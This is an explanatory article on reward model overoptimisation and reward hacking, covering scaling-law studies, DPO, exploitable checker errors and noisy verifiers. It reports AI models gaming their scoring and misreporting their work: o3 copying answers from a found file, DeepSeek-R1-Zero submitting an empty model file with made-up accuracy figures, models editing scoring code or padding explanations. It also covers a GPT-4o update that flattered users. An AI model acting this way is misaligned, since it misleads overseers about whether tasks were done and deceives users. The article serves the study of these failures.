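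Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, proportional to the policy's divergence from the base policy. In these experiments the penalty worked like early stopping, with a stronger penalty making the policy settle sooner. At a given divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy reward than unpenalised runs but no measurable improvement in gold reward, whatever the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and it does not extend to other ways of limiting distance.

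They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, and that α and β never change. Adding up the stages gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single stage would bring. In the invented example, four stages would raise gold reward at d = 2.72 from 0.82 to 1.95. They did not test this, and the formula must break down when the stages become very short.

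### Where the stand-in falls short

A gold reward model also makes errors. One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a confused description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Gao and colleagues print these answers to show that single prompts do not follow the smooth average curve, but the answers also show that a policy can earn gold reward for a wrong answer.

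The experiments measure only the loss from the proxy's failure to match the gold model. Gao and colleagues emphasise that this excludes any further loss from the gold model's failure to match what people want. Errors that the two models share would also hide part of the decline. The main results all come from one kind of task, although the curves looked similar on a second, in which models answered questions using a web browser. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

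### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the dependence on data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest divergence from the base policy that the designers allow, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K).

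Their theoretical model reduces training to selecting one response from many. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a fraction p of the responses are relevant. The base policy chooses among these without knowing their rewards, so it earns their average reward. A trained policy can do better if the comparisons identify good responses and the budget lets it favour them.

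The allowed KL divergence sets one limit on how much the average reward can rise. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by Δ requires at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats of divergence, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). This fits the start of the best-of-n curve, where gold reward rises in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence.

The comparisons set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the remaining responses, so choosing one of them earns only the average. Even if the comparisons revealed the very best of the relevant ones, the highest of N normal draws is expected to exceed the average by no more than σ√(2 ln N). Together, the two limits give

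gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

This holds regardless of how developers build the reward model. The returns to data diminish quickly. For example, increasing 2pM from 2,000 to 20,000 raises the data limit only from 3.9σ to 4.5σ.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset can get within a constant factor of the limit. One way is to pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. With large datasets and budgets, the gain from this method is at least about 1/√2 of the limit. The result also holds for noisy labels if there are enough comparisons to average out the noise.

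#### Choosing the budget

The theory implies that the budget K should grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy without raising the limit. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of draws n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

This is only a growth rate, and a developer would still need gold scores to find the right setting. The fraction p is a stylised quantity with no obvious value for real prompts, and even when p is fixed, the two bounds leave a wide range. For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, ln(pM) is 12.6 nats, or about 815,000 draws, but the ranking method already secures its guaranteed gain at 6.7 nats, or about 2,100 draws.

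#### The experiment

To test how the amount of training data affects the results, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy could reach at any number of draws.

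With noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) fitted these peaks closely, accounting for 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) for all three proxy sizes. Noise that reversed roughly a third of the labels lowered this to about 95% to 96%. Replacing best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which gives exponentially more weight to responses with higher proxy scores, made little difference.

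The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than those figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root reached 99.0% with noiseless labels, compared with 99.2% for the formula, and fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M, although the formula predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. However, they don't separate the effect of a larger dataset from that of a more varied one, because Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts.

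#### Whether gold reward fell

The theory predicts a plateau because its upper bound on the best possible policy's gain stays flat once K exceeds what the data can support. The proof also defines the proxy as the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so raising the proxy can never lower expected gold reward. Expected gold reward can decline only if the reward model uses its data less well than this proxy does.

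The experiment does not settle whether quality eventually falls with real reward models. The fits use only the highest gold reward for each proxy, so they leave out what happens after that peak. Aouad and colleagues plot whole curves for four comparison budgets, but they neither describe nor quantify a decline. Their law therefore describes how the peak depends on data, and evidence for a fall after it has to come from other experiments, including those of Gao and colleagues.

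### Methods without a separate reward model

If a faulty reward model causes the decline, training without one might seem to avoid it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy on people's comparisons directly. It treats the policy as its own reward model and gives each response an implicit reward of

λ ln(π/π₀),

where π is the response's probability under the policy in training, π₀ is its probability under the base policy, and λ controls how strongly the method holds the two together. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred response in each pair above that of the rejected one.

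A small λ allows very large changes in the policy's probabilities. If λ is 0.1, the policy's implied confidence in a preference reaches 90% only when the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over a response of 100 tokens, that averages a factor of about 1.25 per token.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of λ, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the base policy. In runs that let the policy move further, the best results often came after only 25% of one pass through the data.

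The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, though a simple quadratic in d fit them about as well. The smallest models declined almost immediately, while the largest ones trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at classifying preferences barely predicted the quality of the summaries.

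Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to comparison data that many different policies fit equally well. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. Any policy that makes these two equally likely then satisfies DPO's objective. One such policy splits all the probability between them, and another gives almost all of it to the third response, which nobody rated. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move probability to unrated ones without penalty. In a small simulated task, all three methods did this.

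Later experiments found the same pattern in newer models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measured how often a DPO-trained model's answers beat those of its starting model. This rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly for every base model they tried. Stopping when the error on held-out comparisons was lowest did not select the best version. (They propose training several policies on separate parts of the data and favouring responses on which the policies agree, a relative of reward-model ensembles.)

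He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, compared DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. DPO kept getting better at predicting held-out preferences, but its win rate against the base policy peaked and then declined. With reinforcement learning, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together throughout the tested range. They attribute the difference to DPO learning from a fixed set of responses that resembles the policy's own output less and less, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores what the policy currently writes.

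That comparison does not show that reinforcement learning avoids the decline, since performance might have fallen later in the runs. DPO also had the higher win rate at comparable, low levels of KL divergence. The decline can also be very small. In a related comparison of training costs, DPO's win rate against reference answers peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

A decline in a commercial model may become apparent only when people use it. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a flawed reward changed ChatGPT's behaviour.

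#### The sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

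The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the user results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that earned approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the trial.

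This case is weaker evidence of overoptimisation than the laboratory curves. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version trained without the new reward. Its account supports the view that user ratings contributed to the change, but does not show how much.

#### The goblins

The second case began harmlessly. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", an optional personality meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge.

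ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, which implies that goblins came up about 78 times as often in the average Nerdy response as in the average response without that personality. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

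That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which outputs containing the rewarded words become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words even more common. It found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

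*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the case as reward hacking driven by this loop. OpenAI's evidence is strongest for the biased reward and the spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. It shows that the material for a feedback loop was present, but not how much of the increase the loop caused. OpenAI also did not report any loss of accuracy or usefulness, so the case demonstrates the spread of a proxy's quirk through a model and its successors more than a fall in task performance.

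OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered words for them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

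## Which errors in a checker get exploited

Two pass-or-fail checkers with the same error rate can affect training differently. Suppose each passes 10% of the wrong answers that a base policy writes. The first passes wrong answers at random, so any wrong answer earns 0.1 on average, regardless of wording. The second passes every answer containing a certain phrase, which appears in 10% of the base policy's wrong answers. A wrong answer with the phrase earns 1, so training can make the phrase more common and raise the checker's error rate from 10% towards 100%.

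In their survey, Gupta and Joshi also conclude that an error's structure matters more than its rate. They call a false acceptance exploitable if the policy can produce the outputs that trigger it often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Triggers that spread and triggers that fade

To find out which triggers spread, Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment with 51 three-word phrases. They trained OLMo3-7B separately for each phrase, with a checker that passed any answer containing it. They also calculated each phrase's conditional advantage in the base policy, which is how far answers containing the phrase beat the average answer to the same question on true reward, in standard deviations. A positive value means that the phrase tends to accompany correct answers. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

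| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Rewarding the phrase "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the model used it less as it learned to answer correctly. The two phrases that accompany correct answers became more common as correct answers did. Once nearly every answer contained the rewarded phrase, nearly every answer passed, so the model had little left to learn from and stopped improving.

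An unreliable trigger is also harder to exploit. When writing "python" made a wrong answer pass only half the time, the models no longer exploited it. This fits the two-strategy model, in which an exploit spreads only while it passes more often than honest work. Whether a flaw gets exploited also depends on the base policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined two other models had no effect on it.

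Removing some of a checker's errors can lower the trained model's true reward. Egashira and colleagues started with a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the correct sum, then halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above the sum or only the part below it. The narrower range let fewer wrong answers through at the start, but the models ended with lower true reward, probably because training now pushed them to err in one direction.

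Systematic false rejections did less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. Learning to avoid rejections can still use up training time. With one formatting rule, OLMo3-7B ended at 84.6% correct, compared with 93.5% under the exact checker.

Real test suites may contain many errors with no common trigger. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but performance on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps. In the largest group of these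 errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, a wrong answer spread more when many problems shared it, which suggests why the lack of a common trigger matters. Larger models or longer training might still find a common exploit.

### Measuring a checker before training

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether they could predict the effects of training against a checker by measuring only the checker. In their access-control task, the exact reward depends on which of a request's ten features the model's explanation cites.

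A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features' values, and minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. For each request, a computer can find every minimal sufficient set by testing all 1,024 combinations of features. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Recall, R, is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites. The exact reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

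Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this reward in seven ways and measured each flawed checker's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. Ties count as half an error, so a checker that gives everything the same score has a selection error of 0.5. Some test explanations cited the right features, while others cited half of the right features, all ten features, no features or only irrelevant ones. Another kind stated the wrong decision. The researchers also calculated how far each checker's score was above or below the true reward on average. They call a checker optimistic if its average score is above the true reward and pessimistic if it is below.

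The table compares these measurements with the results of training. Every run started from a true reward of 0.731, and two figures in the last column come from two runs.

| What the checker does | Selection error | Score minus true reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
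| Recall only: ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: checks the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Out of date: lacks one of the program's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
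| Coarse: cannot tell certain features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge: a language model identifies the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Four outcomes

#### Padding

The model trained with the sufficiency checker padded its explanations with irrelevant features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations still became shorter, so a check on length would have missed the exploit. In the first run, the checker score reached 0.940 on the test cases while true reward fell to 0.667. The model trained with the recall-only checker behaved the same way and finished with a checker score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

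#### No learning signal

The outcome-only checker usually gave all eight explanations in a group the same score, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update. It has the highest selection error in the table, mainly because of these ties.

#### Dilution

Random misreadings produced an update at every step, but some updates favoured worse explanations. With a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, about 80% of explanations contain at least one error (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). The training method also mattered, since the same noise drove true reward down to 0.083 on a test of eight cases in an earlier version with larger, unrestricted updates.

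#### No clear harm

The out-of-date checker scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, so its errors acted much like a constant offset. The models trained with this checker, the coarse checker or the AI judge finished close to the exact-reward average of 0.871, except for one of the coarse checker's two runs, which ended 0.065 lower.

#### Are optimistic errors worse?

The sufficiency checker and the checker with 15% noise have similar selection errors, and they reduced true reward by nearly the same amount. But the sufficiency checker's score was close to perfect, while the noisy checker's ended at 0.515 in one run, below the true reward of 0.678. A developer looking at the scores would therefore find the sufficiency checker's exploited error harder to notice.

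Arunkumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that optimistic errors do more damage. They fitted the loss against the exact-reward control with

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produce an update,

and found β to be 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of about 2.3. This ratio depends on the last factor. The optimistic checkers that caused the largest losses often gave a whole group the same score, so fewer steps produced an update. Refitting the same 13 runs on selection error alone gives slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic checkers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The result therefore suggests that an optimistic checker does more damage per update, but not that it costs more overall.

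Whether a checker scores too high or too low can also depend on whose outputs it scores. The AI judge scored the test explanations too low, but at the start of training it gave the model's own explanations 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and eight further set-ups, some of which used another model, Phi-3.5-mini. The four outcomes broadly recurred in the two set-ups that covered the range of checkers, although many of the smaller losses were within the margin of error. Models trained with the sufficiency checker always cited more features than their controls. The recall-only checker reduced true reward by 0.122, compared with 0.083 for the sufficiency checker in the same set-up. The ratio between optimistic and pessimistic errors was 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

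The size of the loss did not replicate. The sufficiency checker led to an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but the losses in the ten new runs ranged from 0.017 to 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for the difference. Better fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did raise Phi-3.5-mini's loss from 0.017 to 0.087, so a model may need some skill at the task before the exploit does much damage. A lack of learning signal was sometimes harmful too. In one new run, the outcome-only checker led to a loss of 0.094, about the same as the sufficiency checker.

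These results cover one family of tasks and models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and several of the original figures come from a single run. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the padding model on five real access-control programs it had not seen. It still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though the lead was within the margin of error. Reporting only the combined score can therefore hide padding, even with the exact measure.

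### The dispute over noisy checkers

Researchers also disagree about how much random error a checker can make without harming training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems and corrupted some of the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result for a group of programs. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with accurate tests. At 30%, it lost about 2 points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

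Reversing all of a group's results exactly reverses its update. If this happens with probability p, the expected update is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one, before any limits on update size. At p = 20%, the expected update is therefore still in the right direction, at 60% of the strength. Reversing the results of individual programs did more harm, because it also changes how the programs in a group compare. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 with individual reversals and 0.883 with group reversals, though only two runs used individual reversals.

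*Rate or Fate?* gives a more general theory of random errors. On average, a correct answer earns 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-rejection rate − false-acceptance rate.

If J is positive, training eventually eliminates wrong answers and the noise only slows it down. If J is 0, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, it eliminates correct answers. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, which is not true for the "python" checker.

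The findings of Plesner and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Egashira and colleagues, because they concern different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random errors do not represent a checker's persistent blind spots. They also trained Qwen3 8B with language models as judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. Each result comes from one run.

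#### Does noise lower the final result?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues challenge the prediction that noise only slows learning in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026). They trained two small models on school-level maths problems with false-acceptance and false-rejection rates between 0% and 50%, and found that more computation did not recover all the accuracy lost to these errors. In their fitted equation for the larger model, setting both error rates to 40% reduces accuracy by about 18 points, while going from 8 to 32 answers per question adds only 7.

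Every run made just one pass through the problems, so the runs don't directly test the theory, which concerns unlimited training. They also used a KL penalty, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the theory then predicts a final accuracy that depends on J. Another result in their survey is harder to explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when experimenters reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that setting, where J was 0.4.

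#### Which kind of random error costs more?

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances, but their fitted equations give little support for this. The equation for the larger model predicts that accuracy would rise by 8.5 points with 30% false acceptances alone and by 7.8 points with 30% false rejections alone. The equation for the smaller model predicts that accuracy would fall by 6.1 points with the same rate of false acceptances and by 2.1 points with the same rate of false rejections. The predicted gains may be an artifact of the fit, since each setting had only one run.

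Other results also conflict on which kind of random error does more harm. In *Rate or Fate?*, the model scored 20.8 without noise. With J at 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. Egashira and colleagues found that the more harmful kind depended on the model. With random errors at 50%, Qwen3-1.7B-Base did slightly better with false rejections (84.1%) than with false acceptances (82.2%), while OLMo3-7B did clearly worse with false rejections (80.0% against 87.4%).

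### Errors that help, stall or mislead

Some scoring errors can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simple model of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that makes above-average outputs more likely. The policy has an internal number for each output, and raising that number makes the output more likely. In the simplest case, training changes the number at the rate

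output's probability × (its reward − average reward).

The number for a common, mediocre output can therefore grow faster than the number for a rare, excellent one. This example uses rewards from one of their experiments and invented starting probabilities. The best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best output's number grows at 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.284. The policy soon gives the mediocre output almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and learning almost stops because the best output is both rare and only slightly better than average.

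Now suppose the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1. The average score falls to −0.98, and only the best output scores above it. The best output's number grows at about 0.020 while the mediocre output's falls, so the policy moves directly towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

They classify errors by their effect on training:

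| Error in the proxy | Usual effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Misleads training and can cause reward hacking |
| A bad output that is more common than the best one scores above average but below the best | Can stall learning |
| An output has the wrong score, but that score is below average | Little or no harm, unless it is the best output |
| The base policy almost never produces the wrongly scored output | Little effect |
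| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one scores too low | Can speed up learning |

Errors on rare outputs are safe only for a limited amount of training. The guarantee holds only if an output's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a rare exploit can still eventually dominate the policy's outputs. The proofs also assume a single prompt and exact updates, but real training must sample the best output before reinforcing it. A mediocre output can also help if it resembles the best one.

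Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model that had to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half credit for each instruction, and a stricter one gave credit only when the response followed both. If one instruction was much easier at the start, the model might learn only that one with half credit but learn both with the stricter reward. If the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some other cases, the model learned both instructions with half credit but failed with the stricter reward.

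The classification also shows a weakness in selection error, which counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Developers usually evaluate reward models similarly, by how often the models rank the better output first. Shang and colleagues tried ignoring ranking mistakes when the worse outputs scored below the policy's average and so were unlikely to become more common. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than the standard one, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4. The relationship was much closer in the access-control experiment, but all of that experiment's original runs started from the same base policy.

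## Whether more capable policies exploit the proxy more

Greater capability can make training favour an exploit more or less, because a more capable policy is usually better both at the task and at finding flaws in the scoring. In the two-strategy model, an exploit spreads if it passes more often than honest work, and it spreads faster when the difference in pass rates is larger. Suppose the exploit always passes, and a stronger policy raises the honest pass rate from 0.35 to 0.90. The difference shrinks from 0.65 to 0.10, so the exploit spreads more slowly. Now suppose the honest pass rate stays at 0.35, but a stronger policy raises the exploit's pass rate from 0.20 to 0.90. The difference goes from −0.15 to 0.55, so training switches from suppressing the exploit to reinforcing it.

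### Four simulated tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of whether more capable policies exploit a flawed proxy more. They trained policies on nine such proxies in four simulated environments where they could also calculate the true reward.

| Environment | What the policy controls | Flaws in the proxies |
|---|---|---|
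| Traffic | Self-driving cars among simulated human drivers | Acceleration costs too little; lane changes cost too little; average speed replaces commute time; speed counts only near a merge |
| Pandemic | The strictness of social distancing rules | Health counts for too little; political cost doesn't count |
| Glucose | Insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Health risk and cost of care count as interchangeable |
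| Riverraid, an Atari game | A plane flying over a river | Smooth movement counts for too little; shooting carries an extra penalty |

Some of these proxies include the right considerations but give them the wrong weights. Others use a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed for low congestion. The proxy that counts speed only near a merge measures a sensible quantity in too small an area.

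Pan and colleagues varied a policy's capability by changing the size of its neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as capability grew.

In the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, larger networks could earn more proxy reward and less true reward than smaller ones. Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid, where the two rewards rose together at first and then diverged.

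The researchers varied the precision of actions by rounding the self-driving cars' commands to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered true reward but left proxy reward roughly unchanged. In the pandemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the policy more accurate information about infections, but true reward fell slightly, again with little change in proxy reward. In both cases, the more capable policy settled on behaviour that received about the same proxy reward but less true reward, so the training score would not have revealed the change.

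#### Sudden drops

For four of the proxies, true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold. One rewarded average speed on a highway with an on-ramp. Smaller policies let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed highway traffic a little. Larger policies stopped the cars on the ramp, so they never merged.

Suppose 20 highway cars slow from 25 to 22 metres per second to let one car merge, so that all 21 cars average 22. If the merging car instead stays still on the ramp, the others keep going at 25 and the average is 23.8. The proxy score is higher in the second case, even though the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

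In the pandemic simulation, the larger policies tightened restrictions earlier, before infections had clearly risen. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. The true reward also penalized the political damage of imposing rules without an obvious emergency, and it fell. Someone who cared less about that damage than the researchers did might prefer the larger policies.

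An abrupt drop in real task performance is hard to predict from smaller policies, because policies below the threshold behave acceptably. Pan and colleagues therefore regard such thresholds as a problem for safety monitoring.

These policies received no instructions and had no earlier training that might discourage an exploit, so they are good evidence about what greater capability does when only the proxy shapes the policy. With learned reward models, Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to when gold reward peaked, though they compared only two sizes.

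### When a model can find an exploit and leave it alone

Language models complicate the comparison, because developers train them on many things besides one proxy. A model may come across an exploit and not use it. As a first approximation,

share of runs with an exploit = chance of finding one × chance of using it once found.

Suppose model A finds a workable exploit in 20% of runs and uses it in 80% of those, so it exploits the scoring in 16% of all runs. Model B is far better at finding exploits and finds one in 80% of runs, but it uses it in only 10% of those, so its overall rate is 8%, half of A's. On harder tasks, where honest work often fails, B might use the exploits it finds 30% of the time, which would raise its overall rate to 24%.

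A raw comparison between models can mix up their ability to find exploits, their inclination to use them, the difficulty of the tasks and the safety training that each developer applied. Safety training presumably works mostly by changing a model's inclination to use exploits, but that inclination also depends on the instructions and on what reinforcement learning rewarded.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

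*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on realistic jobs such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job had six steps and could always be completed honestly. The models worked in a closed environment where they could run commands and read and write files. The prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring.

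Software recorded six kinds of exploit, including editing the scoring code, faking intermediate files and reading answers from files not mentioned in the task. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. It found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two commands. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with plausible accuracy figures.

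The exploit rate is the share of runs with at least one such event. It differs from the hack rate because a run can use an exploit and still give the right answer. The table shows the rates for nine of the 13 models on a standard and a harder version of the tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
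| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Capability explains little of this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard version Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in more than a tenth of runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks completed and the standard exploit rate is about 0.26. In Anthropic's Sonnet line, task completion rose with each version listed, while the exploit rate rose and then fell. Task completion also overstates the capability of models that cheat, since the o3 run that copied its answers counts as a completed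 task.

#### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

The two DeepSeek models are the closest thing in the benchmark to a controlled comparison. They share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 was then trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%).

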